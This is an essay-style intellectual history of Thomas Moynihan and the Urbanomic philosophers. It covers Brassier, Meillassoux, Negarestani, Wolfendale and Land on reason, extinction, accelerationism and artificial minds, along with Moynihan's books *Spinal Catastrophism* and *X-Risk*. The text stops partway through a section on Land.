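# Thomas Moynihan and the Urbanomic circle: the philosophical sources of his account of reason and extinction

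## Urbanomic and the philosophers around it

Thomas Moynihan is a British historian of ideas. His best-known book, *X-Risk* (2020), is a history of how people came to realise that humanity could die out, which is his main subject. In the late 2010s he belonged to a loose group of philosophers, bloggers and fiction writers around Urbanomic, a small British publisher, who were arguing about whether thought has any special place in nature and what reason is for. He took some of his views about reason from them, worked out others in opposition to them, and found the rest elsewhere, often in much older books.

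In his doctoral thesis at Oriel College, Oxford, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction*, Moynihan (2019) set out to write a history of the modern habit of worrying about ever more distant and more severe futures. Urbanomic and MIT Press published both of his books, *Spinal Catastrophism* in 2019 and *X-Risk* in 2020. When Carr and DePaulis (2021) had him on their podcast, he was a visiting research associate at St Benet's, Oxford. He was also working, on a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for the university's Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre for research on large-scale risks, which closed in 2024.

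Since then his main academic affiliation has been with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's profile, *Thomas Moynihan*, lists him as a research affiliate, while a biography from The New Centre, an online school of philosophy and theory, describes him as a visiting researcher. Big Think's *Thomas Moynihan* also lists him as an affiliate researcher at Antikythera, a think tank on the philosophy of computation, for which he gave a talk in July 2024. These profiles are undated. The latest firm date for the Cambridge post is May 2025, when the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025) introduced him as a visiting researcher there.

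### The publisher, the journal and the Ccru

Maya B. Kronic founded Urbanomic under the name Robin Mackay, which still appears on the older books. In *Urbanomic*, Mackay (2011) told an audience in Seville that the company began in 2006 with the first volume of *Collapse*, a "journal of philosophical research and development". *Collapse* published academic philosophers alongside scientists, artists and horror writers. In the same spirit, Urbanomic still describes its purpose as treating philosophy as a creative practice and supporting research that no single discipline covers.

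The taste for mixture came from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru, a group at the University of Warwick around Sadie Plant and Nick Land, to which Kronic belonged until 1998. Zoda (2021), in *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere*, calls it "an experimental poststructuralist collective", which is accurate but understates how freely its members mixed philosophy and science fiction. Kronic and the philosopher Ray Brassier later edited Land's writings as *Fanged Noumena*. Urbanomic's catalogue now includes the Ccru, Land, Quentin Meillassoux, Reza Negarestani, Peter Wolfendale and Moynihan. These writers do not share a doctrine, and several reject one another's conclusions outright.

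Moynihan seems to have joined the Urbanomic circle through the internet. The writer Matt Colquhoun recalls, in Xenogothic's *Extinction, Apocalypse and Desire*, that the two have been friends "since Cave Twitter coalesced into the Vast Abrupt". Cave Twitter was a group of Twitter accounts whose owners were reading Land and the Ccru, and the Vast Abrupt was the online magazine that grew out of it. In Xenogothic's *Cyberfeminist Beginnings, Cyberfeminist Ends*, Colquhoun remembers 2018 as an exciting year there, with people inventing new kinds of accelerationism in public. This is one friend's memory, and it is evidence of the company Moynihan kept rather than of what he believed. In *Unveiling Thomas Moynihan's Spinal Catastrophism*, Erkan (2019) warned readers not to class his work as Negarestani's "theory-fiction", which is philosophy presented through invented authors, documents and events.

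### Two arguments about a world without thought

Urbanomic's early reputation rested on speculative realism, a label that comes from a 2007 workshop at Goldsmiths, in London, with Brassier, Meillassoux, Graham Harman and Iain Hamilton Grant, who later wrote the foreword to *Spinal Catastrophism*. Progressive Geographies' *Urbanomic* (2010) announced a Tate Britain event on speculative realism's influence on contemporary art, at which Mackay, Grant and the critic Mark Fisher were to appear. The four philosophers from the workshop agreed on little except their opposition to what Meillassoux named correlationism, the claim that we only ever have access to mind and world together and so can never conceive of either on its own.

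Meillassoux's case against it, in *After Finitude* (2006), starts from ordinary geology.

1. Scientists date events that happened before there was any life. The Earth, for instance, formed about 4.5 billion years ago. Meillassoux calls such statements "ancestral".
2. Correlationists cannot take an ancestral statement at face value, because they deny that we can make sense of a world apart from its relation to thought, and at that date nobody was thinking. They have to add a rider: the Earth formed then *for us*, as people today reconstruct the past from present evidence.
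3. The rider turns the statement upside down. A geologist means that the Earth came first and minds came later. With the rider, the early Earth depends on a reconstruction that people made billions of years afterwards.
4. An ancestral statement therefore has its literal meaning or no meaning at all, and anyone who accepts the science has to give up correlationism.

A correlationist can reply that many events go unwitnessed, such as a vase falling in an empty house, but that a visitor would have seen the vase fall. Meillassoux answers that the vase falls in a world where perceiving already goes on, whereas geologists can date a time before there was any perceiving, and so must be able to think about how perceiving began. A follower of Kant has a stronger objection, that the conditions of knowledge are not things in time and so cannot be dated. Meillassoux replies that nobody can meet those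 conditions without a body, and that bodies come into existence at particular times.

Brassier, who translated the book into English, accepts the conclusion about the early Earth but doubts much of the rest. In an interview with the philosopher Richard Marshall, he separates two claims called correlationism. He accepts the first, that we cannot know objects without concepts, but thinks it is a fallacy to conclude, as the second does, that we can never tell whether objects match our concepts. This distinction considerably weakens Meillassoux's dilemma. Needing concepts to think about the young Earth does not imply that the Earth depended on them, so a modest Kantian can take the geologist's claims literally. Brassier also objects to Meillassoux's solution, an intellectual intuition by which reason grasps reality directly, because relying on it assumes in advance that the order of thought fits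 the order of things.

Brassier's own argument concerns the future. In *Nihil Unbound* (2007) he asked what philosophers should make of the scientific forecast that the physical conditions for life and thought will one day cease to exist. The Sun will burn out, and leaving the solar system would only postpone the end, because in the cosmology Brassier relies on, matter itself eventually falls apart. Most people reply that this is absurdly far off and that nobody will be there to experience it. Brassier takes the second point as his premise. If nobody can experience the extinction of thought, then nobody faces it as a possibility in the way that each of us faces our own death. Yet we understand the forecast and have grounds for it, so we can understand something that nobody could ever experience.

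That is already a problem for phenomenology, the tradition that traces all meaning back to lived experience, no matter when the catastrophe comes. If Brassier is right, understanding has already separated from living. He concluded that thinking has interests of its own, which need not serve survival. When he told Marshall that the concept of extinction is "transcendental rather than empirical", he meant that it concerns what makes thought possible and is not a prediction about the world.

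The fact that thinking will one day stop does not explain what thinking is. The argument works against philosophers who had made life the source of all sense, but it has little effect on others. Brassier became dissatisfied with it too. The blog Anarchai (2011) printed remarks, evidently his, in which the writer admitted that the book lacked a proper justification for what it built on extinction and promised to supply one from the work of Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher who died in 1989.

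Brassier faced a further difficulty, which he calls the paradox of nihilism. If nothing matters, then the thought that nothing matters does not matter either, and everyone can carry on as before. He answers that knowing a truth, even a bleak one, makes a difference to thinking. But this answer assumes a standard by which a true thought is better, as a thought, than a false one. *Nihil Unbound* did not explain where such a standard might come from, and in places Brassier helped to undermine it, because he had sided with the eliminative materialists, who expect neuroscience to replace all talk of beliefs and desires.

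### Reasons and causes

Brassier found in Sellars a distinction between describing someone and holding them to a standard. Suppose a woman believes that the last bus leaves at eleven, and a friend asks why. One kind of answer gives the causes of her belief: light from a printed timetable reached her eyes, her brain stored the pattern, and she is trusting. Another kind gives her reason, which is that eleven is the last time on the timetable. The friend then points out that this is the weekday timetable and today is Sunday. The causal account is still true, but her reason no longer supports the belief, and she ought to change her mind.

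That "ought" is what philosophers call a norm, a standard by which a judgement counts as correct or incorrect. Even a complete list of causes would not include it. For Sellars, to call someone a thinker is to place them in the "space of reasons", where people make claims, ask each other for grounds and take claims back. Brassier told Marshall that he himself had missed this in 2007. He still thinks that scientists may end up discarding "belief" or "desire" as descriptions of what goes on in the head. But they would do so because they had a better explanation, and judging it better relies on a norm. Any argument against the practice of giving reasons is therefore itself an instance of that practice.

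None of this requires anything supernatural. In an earlier essay, Brassier insisted that meaning is produced by meaningless mechanisms in the brain and in society, and he still holds, with Sellars, that language-using animals reason by following rules. Critics can fairly ask how behaviour that merely has a pattern gives rise to rules that bind people. Sellarsians reply that people make rules binding by correcting one another. Philosophers have long disputed whether that is enough, and the Urbanomic writers have not settled the question.

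Sellars paired the distinction with an attack on "the given", the idea that some experiences or insights are self-justifying and so give knowledge a foundation. He held that every judgement must be assessed against other judgements. Neorationalism starts from this position and holds that reason is a rule-governed social practice that can revise itself and need not be confined to humans. Wolfendale, in *Introduction*, says that he did not coin the term but that people have consistently used it for Brassier, Negarestani and himself. His test for a neorationalist is whether they reject "all rational intuition in the name of reason", including any intuitive grasp of what reason itself is like.

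Others use the term more broadly. Sacilotto (2022), in the summer-school course *The Rise of Neorationalism*, also counted Meillassoux as a neorationalist. Wolfendale's test would exclude Meillassoux, whose escape from correlationism depends on just such an intuition. The narrower use is more informative, and it explains why the view extends beyond human beings. If being a reasoner means being able to take part in a practice, biology does not settle who can be one. Negarestani built *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) on that idea.

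### What to accelerate

Many of the same people also argued about politics. Accelerationists hold that we should intensify or redirect the technological and economic forces of capitalism instead of resisting them. Kronic and Armen Avanessian collected the main texts in *#Accelerate*, which Urbanomic published in 2014. But Newson (2026) observes in *Artificial reason* that accelerationists could hardly agree on whether capitalism, its internal contradictions, technology in general, or AI was supposed to speed up. In Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), Colquhoun complains that many self-described accelerationists do not know what the position claims.

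Land's version goes back to the Ccru. He sees capital as a self-feeding loop in which profit pays for machines, machines raise profit, and the process heads towards an intelligence that has no further use for people. He welcomes this. *Notes on Blacceleration*, published in e-flux, describes his story of accelerating capital as also a story of "inevitable human obsolescence".

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to embrace technology without accepting human obsolescence. In their manifesto of May 2013, which Monoskop excerpts, they attacked a left devoted to "localism, direct action, and relentless horizontalism" and called for a politics at ease with abstraction, complexity and technology. They wanted the left to take over what capitalism has built and put it to other uses. According to the e-flux essay, they lose much of what made the position accelerationist once they put a human subject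 back in charge. Wolfendale's definition of accelerationism, which Newson quotes, partly answers this objection. He thinks of the end of capitalism, like the end of feudalism, as a long and complex transition that people can speed up, and he denies that anyone has to make life worse to bring it about.

Brassier and Negarestani proposed instead to accelerate the capacity of reasoning beings to remake themselves. Negarestani argues in his essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" that committing oneself to being human means accepting that reason may revise what "human" means, without a fixed end point. Brassier defended a similar outlook as Prometheanism, the refusal to assume any preset limit on how far we may transform ourselves and our world.

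The break with Land was personal as well as philosophical. Negarestani had made his name with *Cyclonopedia*, a work of theory-fiction that used a good deal of Ccru jargon. He told Gironi in *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind* that it now felt like a different person's book and that some of his readers felt betrayed. He called Land one of the greatest living writers of English, but also a conservative whose seductive prose hides outdated cybernetics and a social Darwinism that a physics undergraduate could refute. Brassier told Marshall that he had admired Land's audacity, but that Land's contempt for philosophical discipline had been intellectually disastrous and seemed to have led Land into the "neo-reaction" of the far right. Negarestani was also dissatisfied with the left programme. He asked Gironi where its plan for education was, since people have to learn to reason together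 before they can determine anything collectively.

Behind the insults is the distinction between reasons and causes. Land gives a causal account of why intelligence grows, but he dismisses the question of whether its conclusions or aims are correct. His critics think this leaves out what makes it intelligence. A follower of Land can reply that markets and machines will keep developing whether or not anyone can justify it. That may be right as a prediction, but it gives no reason to welcome the result, as Land does. The dispute continues. *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, published by Triple Ampersand in 2025, is the text of a talk that, judging by its references, Negarestani gave. The speaker announces at the start that the talk is "not going to be polite" to a position whose own claims make it immune to reasons.

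### The programme in 2026

Accelerationism "might have faded as a movement" along with the online platforms that sustained it, according to an essay in e-flux (2025). Neorationalism has lasted better. In October 2025 Urbanomic published Wolfendale's *The Revenge of Reason*, 440 pages of essays from the previous fifteen years with a preface by Brassier, in the same series as *Spinal Catastrophism*. In a short account of the book, Wolfendale (2026) puts revision at the centre. He describes reason as the ability to keep changing the rules by which we think, rather than as building up from foundations, and freedom as the same ability applied to our desires and projects. His example is the mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard, who was used to being the cleverest person in the room until a fellow student immediately solved a problem that had defeated him. Gorard found this liberating. He no longer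 had to do pure mathematics just to meet other people's expectations, and he turned to applied problems that he liked better.

Newson's review, the most searching response so far, traces what freedom requires in Wolfendale's theory. A free being sets its own goals, which requires norms. Norms require reasoning, and reasoning requires language, which can be extended without limit. But Wolfendale denies that large language models understand reasons, and compares them to trained parrots. Newson argues that something other than fluent language must then make the difference, and that Wolfendale can no longer be so sure that animals lack it. Wolfendale could reply that using a language means taking on commitments and answering for them, which is more than producing sentences. He would still need to explain how to tell when a speaker, or an animal, does that.

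In her other main objection, Newson asks why we should prefer justice, or anything else, if beings like us may revise any value we hold. Wolfendale answers that we should care about freedom, our own and other people's, whoever we are and whatever we want. Newson points out that this makes the endless revision of goals a final goal after all, and one we are not free to give up. She thinks he has only found a new name for what older philosophers called the good. That seems right, though it is less damaging than she suggests. The bus passenger must care whether her beliefs are correct if she is to count as having reasons for them, and Wolfendale needs caring about freedom to be unavoidable in the same way. He has not shown that it is, or that a being who cannot avoid valuing its own freedom must also value everyone else's.

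## Spinal Catastrophism: Moynihan's first book and Nick Land's legacy

Brassier, Negarestani and Wolfendale all defend reason by distinguishing what caused a belief from whether it is correct. Moynihan's first book, *Spinal Catastrophism* (2019), is about thinkers who conflated the two. It is a history of the idea that the human backbone is a record of disasters. According to this doctrine, humans stand upright and talk because of a series of accidents in natural history. Each accident altered our ancestors' bodies, and evolution built on the alterations instead of starting afresh, so anyone who knew how to read a spine could recover the accidents from it. The doctrine also holds that mental suffering is a late effect of these accidents. In Urbanomic's summary of the book, "psychic ailments are ultimately afflictions of the spine".

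### From standing up to speaking

Moynihan took the doctrine from *Barker Speaks*, the Ccru's mock interview with an invented Professor Barker, which Kronic and Brassier reprinted among Land's collected writings. Barker's argument about speech starts with an animal that swims or crawls with its head in line with its spine. When its descendants stand up, the head has to turn through a right angle to keep facing forwards. The turn produces a face and bends the passage between the lungs and the mouth. Air from the chest now hits the roof of the mouth, and Barker calls the resulting vocal apparatus a "crash-site". It produces howls and clicks, which people organise into vowels and consonants. Barker also blames upright posture for a long list of ailments, including bad backs and "most of the human psychoneuroses".

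Some of this has support in anatomy. Ekström (2024) reports wide agreement across disciplines that the descent of the human larynx to its low position in the throat, with other changes to the vocal tract, gave our ancestors a larger range of speech sounds. Others had announced that the theory was refuted, but Ekström replies that the version they attacked was never prominent among speech scientists. Barker does not mention that a lower larynx also makes choking easier, because the routes for food and air overlap more. How much upright walking contributed to the change is less certain. No evidence supports the final step, from posture to neurosis. Many people have both anxiety and a bad back, but that does not show that one causes the other.

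Moynihan makes a similar argument about reason instead of speech. In the chapter *Cervical Zenith* he discusses Kant's comparison of reason to a globe. The earth looks like an endless plane to anyone standing on it, but we can know it is a sphere of definite size. Experience is likewise endless, while reason has fixed limits, and for Kant those limits are what make a judgement correct or incorrect. Moynihan then turns to Kant's *Physical Geography*, where people locate themselves by extending the line of the body up into the sky and down into the ground. The angle between that line and the earth's axis gives their latitude, since it is zero at the pole and a right angle at the equator. Only an upright animal has a spine that continues the earth's radius, so our ability to perform this kind of abstraction seems to depend on an accident of anatomy.

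This argument is ingenious but weak. Gravity determines the vertical, and a surveyor could find it while lying down, using a weight on a string. Even if people did get the idea of latitude from standing up, that would not show whether a measurement was right.

### Professor Barker and geotrauma

In the interview, Barker describes working for NASA on how to tell intelligent signals from merely complex ones, falling out with his colleagues, and turning to Freud during the stressful period that followed. Freud thought of a trauma as a shock too strong for someone to absorb, which stays in the mind and keeps producing symptoms. Barker applies this idea to the planet. Between 4.5 and 4 billion years ago, constant collisions kept the earth molten. As collisions became rarer, the surface cooled into a crust and trapped the heat underneath, which still moves the continents and feeds volcanoes. Barker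 calls this heat a memory of violence from outside, and he treats what has happened on the surface since, including life, as its symptoms.

This is geotrauma, the idea that living things carry the earth's violent history within them. Mammals, for example, flourished after the impact and eruptions that killed the dinosaurs. For Barker, a patient who talks about his mother is therefore going back to that catastrophe rather than to his own childhood.

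The core's heat is partly an effect of ancient collisions, but that does not make it a memory of them, just as a dent is not a memory of the blow that caused it. Barker would agree that nobody remembers the collisions, because he wants a trauma that belongs to no one. But if the trauma belongs to no one, he has no grounds for calling it pain.

The theory suited Land, who already regarded the history of reason as a history of violence. Kronic and Brassier explain in their introduction to Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011) that Land reversed Kant's account of reason's discipline over our animal side. Kant thought this discipline followed from reason's authority, but Land thought that intimidating the animal produced reason in the first place, so that behind Kant's orderly trial of reason lay "a bloody military coup".

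Moynihan writes about Barker as if he were a real person. In Urbanomic's *TH1. Barker Spoke*, an extract from the book, he gives Barker a birth year (1952), a chair in "Anorganic Semiotics", a body of lost and suppressed papers, and a rumoured retirement to an island in the Sunda Strait, where Krakatoa is. As Erkan points out, Moynihan also cites a 1992 paper by Barker that exists only in the Ccru's fiction. He uses real people as Barker's sources too. In *Vertebral Euhemerism*, Moynihan has Barker explain his own bodily tics with an idea from Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist who argued in the 1930s that energies in the nerves preserve memories across the ages.

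Kronic had already written something similar. *A Brief History of Geotrauma* (2011, readthis.wtf) mixes Freud with invented theorists and describes a committee that makes up a reclusive author, plainly modelled on Negarestani, to spread the theory.

Barker, an invented figure, gives Moynihan a single doctrine to write about. The people in the book never formed a school, but they look like one when Barker is their common heir. Barker also lets Moynihan state the doctrine in its strongest form without endorsing it. Woodard (2021), reviewing *Spinal Catastrophism* in the journal *Pulse*, thinks that because Barker is invented, readers can see that they may be both sceptical and immersed.

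It makes the book less reliable as history, though. Barker is fictional, so his debt to Velikovsky is no evidence that Velikovsky influenced anyone. Some readers also take Barker for a real person. Travis Chi Wing Lau, a literary scholar and poet, introduces him as a "late twentieth-century thinker" whose idea people seem to have forgotten. Erkan recognises the fiction and, despite his warning against the comparison with Negarestani, calls the book an "altogether unique mode" of theory-fiction. The distinction is reasonable, because the narrator's professor is imaginary but most of the books he is supposed to have read are real.

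### The history behind the doctrine

In *The Law of Superposition & the Biogenetic Law*, Moynihan traces spinal catastrophism to two older ideas. The first comes from the seventeenth-century Danish geologist Nicolas Steno, who realised that lower layers of rock are older, so digging down means going back in time. The second is recapitulation, which Fallon (2023) defines as the belief that growing embryos rapidly re-enact their own evolutionary histories. Anyone who accepts both ideas can read the body as a record of its evolutionary past, much as geologists read layers of rock.

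Recapitulation grew out of German philosophy in the late eighteenth century. In 1784 Johann Gottfried Herder put the upright spine at the centre of his account of human origins, as Moynihan recalls in *The Oldest System-Programme of Cosmotraumatics*. Friedrich Schelling and the nature philosophers then described nature as one long development that eventually produces mind. The fullest account of *Spinal Catastrophism* is a Croatian article, *Izgubljena temporalnost spinalnog katastrofizma*. In it, Grgić (2024) explains that the unconscious originally belonged to this picture of nature and meant that each of us contains the whole history from lifeless matter to civilisation. Freud's unconscious is narrower and mostly goes back only to early childhood.

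In his foreword, Iain Hamilton Grant asks how far such a journey extends. He asks whether, if every stage of nature contains the earlier ones, there is a final stage that contains them all, and whether the contents go back only to the first animals or as far as rock. He thinks the answers must go together, and he doubts that the human head is the highest stage or that the descent has a fixed end. He adds that drawing or describing nature is itself something nature does, and so changes what there is to describe.

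Physiologists gave the philosophers some encouragement to think that the spinal cord might have a mind of its own. Marshall Hall, who worked on beheaded eels and snakes, showed that the cord can turn a sensation into a movement without the brain. In 1807 Hegel had rejected the idea of extra souls in the spine, but according to *German Idealism & Nature's Most Sublime Flower*, Schopenhauer relished it.

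Later in the century the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson divided the nervous system into three levels by evolutionary age. He explained madness as the failure of the newest level, after which the older ones take over. Grgić reports Moynihan's joke that, as far as our inner lizard is concerned, a delirious patient is perfectly well. A doctor who calls the patient ill therefore needs a standard for how a person ought to function, which Jackson's explanation leaves out.

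Early psychoanalysts could also draw on "organic memory", the theory that heredity is a kind of memory through which bodies inherit their ancestors' experiences. Freud took this furthest in a manuscript he never published, which was found in 1983 among the papers of his follower Sándor Ferenczi. He arranged the neuroses in a series, from anxiety hysteria through obsession and paranoia to mania, and proposed that the series repeats what early humans went through in the ice age. Ferenczi was bolder in print, arguing in *Thalassa* (1924) that our ancestors never got over leaving the water, and that sex and sleep are attempts to go back. He thought the mother was a symbol of the sea, rather than the reverse.

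Barker's most direct source is the novelist J. G. Ballard. In Ballard's *The Drowned World* (1962), a flooded, overheated earth awakens ancient memories in the survivors. One character, Dr Bodkin, explains that moving down the spinal cord means moving back through evolution, and he places the transition from gill-breathing fish to air-breathing amphibians where the chest meets the lower back. In *Ballardian Kinesics*, Moynihan ranks Ballard first among Barker's forerunners.

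Very little of this is still accepted biology. Embryos of related species resemble one another at early stages, but they do not pass through the adult forms of their ancestors. Barker calls the theory that they do "widely discredited", although he thinks biologists overreacted. People do not inherit memories of the ice age either. Freud had to assume, with Lamarck, that children inherit what their parents acquire, but there is no known genetic mechanism for inheriting an experience. Palaeontologists no longer believe that dinosaurs had a second brain in their hips, another of Moynihan's examples. Barker also relies on Elaine Morgan's theory that our ancestors began to walk upright during a semi-aquatic phase, which most palaeoanthropologists have never accepted. Grgić treats as established the doubtful idea that newer layers of the brain are stacked on top of a "reptilian" one, but reptiles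 and mammals share the same basic brain divisions. Steno's law and Hall's reflexes are still accepted, as is the modest point that evolution has to work with old parts.

### Does Moynihan believe it?

Urbanomic says that biology has not made the idea obsolete, because the idea "dramatises" lasting philosophical problems about time, identity and how to reconcile human experience with natural history. The idea could dramatise these problems even if it were false.

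The best evidence is Moynihan's opening chapter, *A Giga-Annum of Genealogy*. Drawing on Robert Brandom, an American philosopher in the tradition of Sellars, it begins by defining philosophical genealogy as showing that what people take for their reasons are really causes. Marx and Freud exposed the hidden causes of only some beliefs, in order to arrive at better ones, so they still relied on reason. Barker's "hypergenealogy" applies to every belief. If all beliefs are mere effects, none is better justified than any other, including the belief in hypergenealogy. Its followers can therefore only produce more claims, without offering anyone a reason to agree with them.

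Moynihan himself calls the doctrine a "heresy" and allows that its supporters may be wrong-headed. He is therefore writing its history, partly in the voice of its supporters, without endorsing it. In his review of Negarestani that same year, he also attacked philosophies that return mind to nature.

Moynihan's sympathy for the doctrine is harder to judge. He states that "for a nature with a history, an anatomy is just a memory" without distancing himself from the claim. He also explains that the doctrine attracts people because it promises to make thinking part of the earth's creative history instead of a report on it. He calls this excess "pollent", an old word for powerful, and contrasts it with "prudent" suspicion. He later reused the two adjectives for rival pictures of nature. He may well have thought that the doctrine was false but that the philosophers who dismissed it had not solved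 its problem.

The book's first readers interpreted it differently. According to Xenogothic's *Spinal Catastropism*, Colquhoun was proud at the launch in October 2019 to see Moynihan "carrying forward the post-Ccru torch". Woodard thinks Moynihan is trying to override the philosophers who answer genealogy by appealing to norms, and asks how mind can think about nature if the two are indistinguishable. For example, if a theory of earthquakes is just another upheaval of the earth, it is hard to see what would make it a good theory. Grant's foreword doesn't answer this question, and Woodard, who works in the same tradition, admits that he has the problem too.

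He makes it more pressing by bringing up race, which Moynihan barely mentions. Some nineteenth-century writers used these schemes of higher and lower development to rank human beings. We need the standards that hypergenealogy gives up if we are to say that these writers were wrong, and not just that something caused their beliefs.

Lau came to the book because of its dedication, "To my scoliosis", a condition Lau shares. Lau was most interested in "railway spine", a Victorian diagnosis for passengers who suffered memory loss, poor sleep and back pain after accidents. Autopsies found no injury, and some people who claimed to have it had only watched a crash. Lau sees it as a form of hysteria for men, at a time when men were supposed to be upright and productive. Lau also asks whether any vision of progress can avoid treating disabled people as failures. Lau worries about being defined by spinal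 trauma, but also finds comfort in a theory in which every human back is damaged.

The last chapter takes the doctrine to its conclusion. Schopenhauer had made release from suffering depend on extinction. Eduard von Hartmann, a later German pessimist, saw that nature might simply produce another suffering species, and concluded that the whole process of the world had to end. Moynihan writes in this spirit that "[w]e must remove the potential for any other future nervous systems—anywhere", a line that Erkan quotes. Erkan takes the fatalism to be tongue-in-cheek, the work of someone well aware of real threats to the planet, and finds a guarded optimism in the postscript. There is good reason to doubt that Moynihan means the line literally, since a doctrine on which nothing is better or worse cannot impose a duty, even a duty to destroy everything. But Hartmann's worry that minds might arise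 again if ours died out is about the universe and does not depend on the doctrine. Moynihan returned to it in *X-Risk*, without invoking Professor Barker.

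## Moynihan's review of Negarestani: reason, rules and artificial minds

In the same year as *Spinal Catastrophism*, Moynihan published a defence of the standards that Professor Barker's followers give up. In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, Moynihan (2019) reviews Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) at length and agrees with nearly all of it. He adds a history of what happens to philosophers who overlook norms, and uses it to assess the dangers of AI.

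### Kanzi's education

*Intelligence and Spirit* is about what a machine would need to have a mind. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, Negarestani defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an artificial agent, or group of agents, with at least all the capacities of a human agent. These include working out what to do as well as what is true, so a program that only finds its way through a maze does not qualify.

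Negarestani approaches the problem through a thought experiment in which he starts with a simple automaton that has a few sensors, adds one capacity at a time, and asks what each addition makes possible. In *Reengineering Philosophy*, the published version of his conversation with Mackay at the New York launch, Mackay compares the method to building with parts from various suppliers. Negarestani borrows from computer science, speech research and logic, and expects others to replace the parts as these fields advance.

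At first the automaton can only detect and track things around it. It may react differently to hot and cold, but only as a thermostat does. This changes when it joins agents who already speak. These guardians treat its noises as moves in a conversation. They ask for its reasons, point out when it contradicts itself, and expect it to take back what it cannot defend. By learning to answer them, it learns what follows from what, and that things may not be as they seem to it. It is now what the philosopher Jay Rosenberg called a CHILD, a "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree".

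Negarestani names it Kanzi, after a bonobo who had learned an artificial language. The bonobo once asked for a stick and marshmallows near a fire and made himself a dessert. The imaginary Kanzi ends its education by toasting a marshmallow under the stars, over a fire it has built.

An Effective Altruism Forum review, *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, emphasises that Negarestani sees language as a way to store thoughts and to think, as well as to communicate. He models it with ludics, a branch of logic developed by Jean-Yves Girard, in which a claim's meaning depends on how it fares in an exchange of moves and countermoves. He is also concerned with human pupils, and TripleAmpersand Journal (2019) picked out a digression in which he blames educational institutions for keeping thought in chains.

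In *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, a chapter that Urbanomic excerpted, Negarestani raises the obvious objection that Kanzi's guardians already have minds. He admits to a "sleight of hand" in assuming finished general intelligences to explain how to make one. He thinks human guardians would do just as well, but using them would still leave the origin of language unexplained, so he turns to that next.

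Moynihan concludes from the story that a mind is something one has to earn. His title adapts Wordsworth's line about the child being father of the man, and *Geist* is Hegel's word for mind as something a community shares. He compares having a mind to being a knight or a citizen. Knighthood is a status, made up of what a knight may do and what he must answer for, so examining his body would never reveal it. In 1784 Kant described enlightenment in a similar way, as growing out of an immaturity that is our own fault. Moynihan reads Kanzi's education as a small-scale example of that process.

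### Why facts are not enough

The argument underneath is an extension of Sellars's distinction between reasons and causes. Moynihan spreads it over many pages, but it has four steps.

1. To describe the world is to say something that could be wrong. A noise that could never be mistaken would not describe anything.
2. A description is wrong when the speaker ought to have given a different one. Anyone who can be wrong is therefore subject to a norm.
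3. A list of facts about speakers records what they do say. However long it gets, it never includes what they should have said.
4. Describing therefore depends on some language that does not itself describe. People use words like "should" and "must" to govern their descriptions, and not to report further facts.

His example is the rule that Kanzi ought not to use words incorrectly. Suppose Kanzi calls every marshmallow a stone. A complete record of its speech would show a regular habit, but not that the habit is a mistake. It is a mistake only because it breaks the rule, which also covers marshmallows Kanzi will never see. Philosophers call a sentence extensional if its truth depends only on what actually exists and happens, and intensional if it also depends on what would hold in other circumstances. Rules are intensional, and Moynihan points out that laws of nature are too.

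Guardians make mistakes too, so a pattern in their corrections can itself be incorrect. People once called whales fish, for example, and corrected children who did not. This is a problem for a sceptic who adds the guardians' corrections to the record and says that the rule is simply the pattern in them.

Moynihan holds that "is" and "ought" have different functions in language, and that expecting one to serve the other's function is a category mistake. He does not think that norms are mysterious objects, and he quotes Negarestani's advice to always look for the physical conditions of thinking. This modesty makes his argument hard to refute but limits what it can prove about machines. The argument shows that "correct" does not mean "frequent" or anything else a list of facts could capture, but not that a machine could never learn to follow rules from a great many facts. Human children learn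 to follow rules after hearing a finite number of sentences.

### Two senses of "possible"

Moynihan next distinguishes two senses of "possible". Something can be possible in the sense that it is consistent with a rule, or in the sense that it can come about. In chess, a player can physically slide a bishop straight up the board, but the rules don't allow that move. There are also countless legal games that nobody will ever play. Moynihan thinks consistency has priority, because people must be consistent to say anything at all about what might come about.

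He argues that philosophers have repeatedly reduced being consistent with a rule to being able to happen. He calls the result the Framework of Plenitude, after the Principle of Plenitude, Arthur Lovejoy's name for the thesis that every genuine possibility is realized at some time. If the only test of a possibility is whether it happens, how things should be no longer differs from how they are. A philosopher can remove this difference by starting either from how things should be or from how they are.

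Leibniz closed the gap between facts and norms by raising the facts to the level of the norms. On his view, called prudent plenitude, nature is as full of value and justice as it can be, so anything missing from the world must be missing for a good reason. Moynihan's slogan for this is that whatever is, is just. Later thinkers brought the norms down to the facts, and for them Moynihan turns the slogan into a pun: whatever is just is just whatever is. On their view, called pollent plenitude, nature is sheer productive power, and the only justification for a thing is that it is realized.

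Both views make judgement easier than it should be. Leibniz could treat any error as a local blemish on a world that, taken as a whole, is just. On the pollent view, no judgement is better than another, and people can only produce more of them. Both views imply that little depends on getting things right, and Moynihan calls them both cradles.

The symmetry is a little too neat. As Moynihan concedes in a footnote, people who hold the pollent view may accept that some possibilities never come about, so they need not believe Lovejoy's principle. They share something narrower with Leibniz, a refusal to separate being legitimate from being real. Moynihan also finds pollent plenitude in many places, including Schelling, Nietzsche, Deleuze, depth psychology and the academic habit of writing about "temporalities" in the plural. He would need to argue most of these cases separately. Some of the thinkers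 he criticises are the same nature philosophers and psychoanalysts whose ideas he retold with relish in *Spinal Catastrophism* later that year.

### Land and Mr Mystic

The charge fits Land best. In blog posts that Moynihan quotes, Land argues that electronic computers have abolished the difference between theory and practice, because the same string of numbers can both represent something and do something. "Programs are data", he writes, and he thinks this makes it nonsense to say that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". In his view, a machine needs only a "will-to-think", a drive to increase its own intelligence, to start improving itself. Moynihan counts this as pollent plenitude because such an intelligence can be better only if there is more of it.

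Programming offers a good reply to Land. A program with a bug is data like any other, but to call the fault a bug, a programmer has to know what the program was supposed to do. She can write that down too, but then someone can ask whether she wrote it down correctly.

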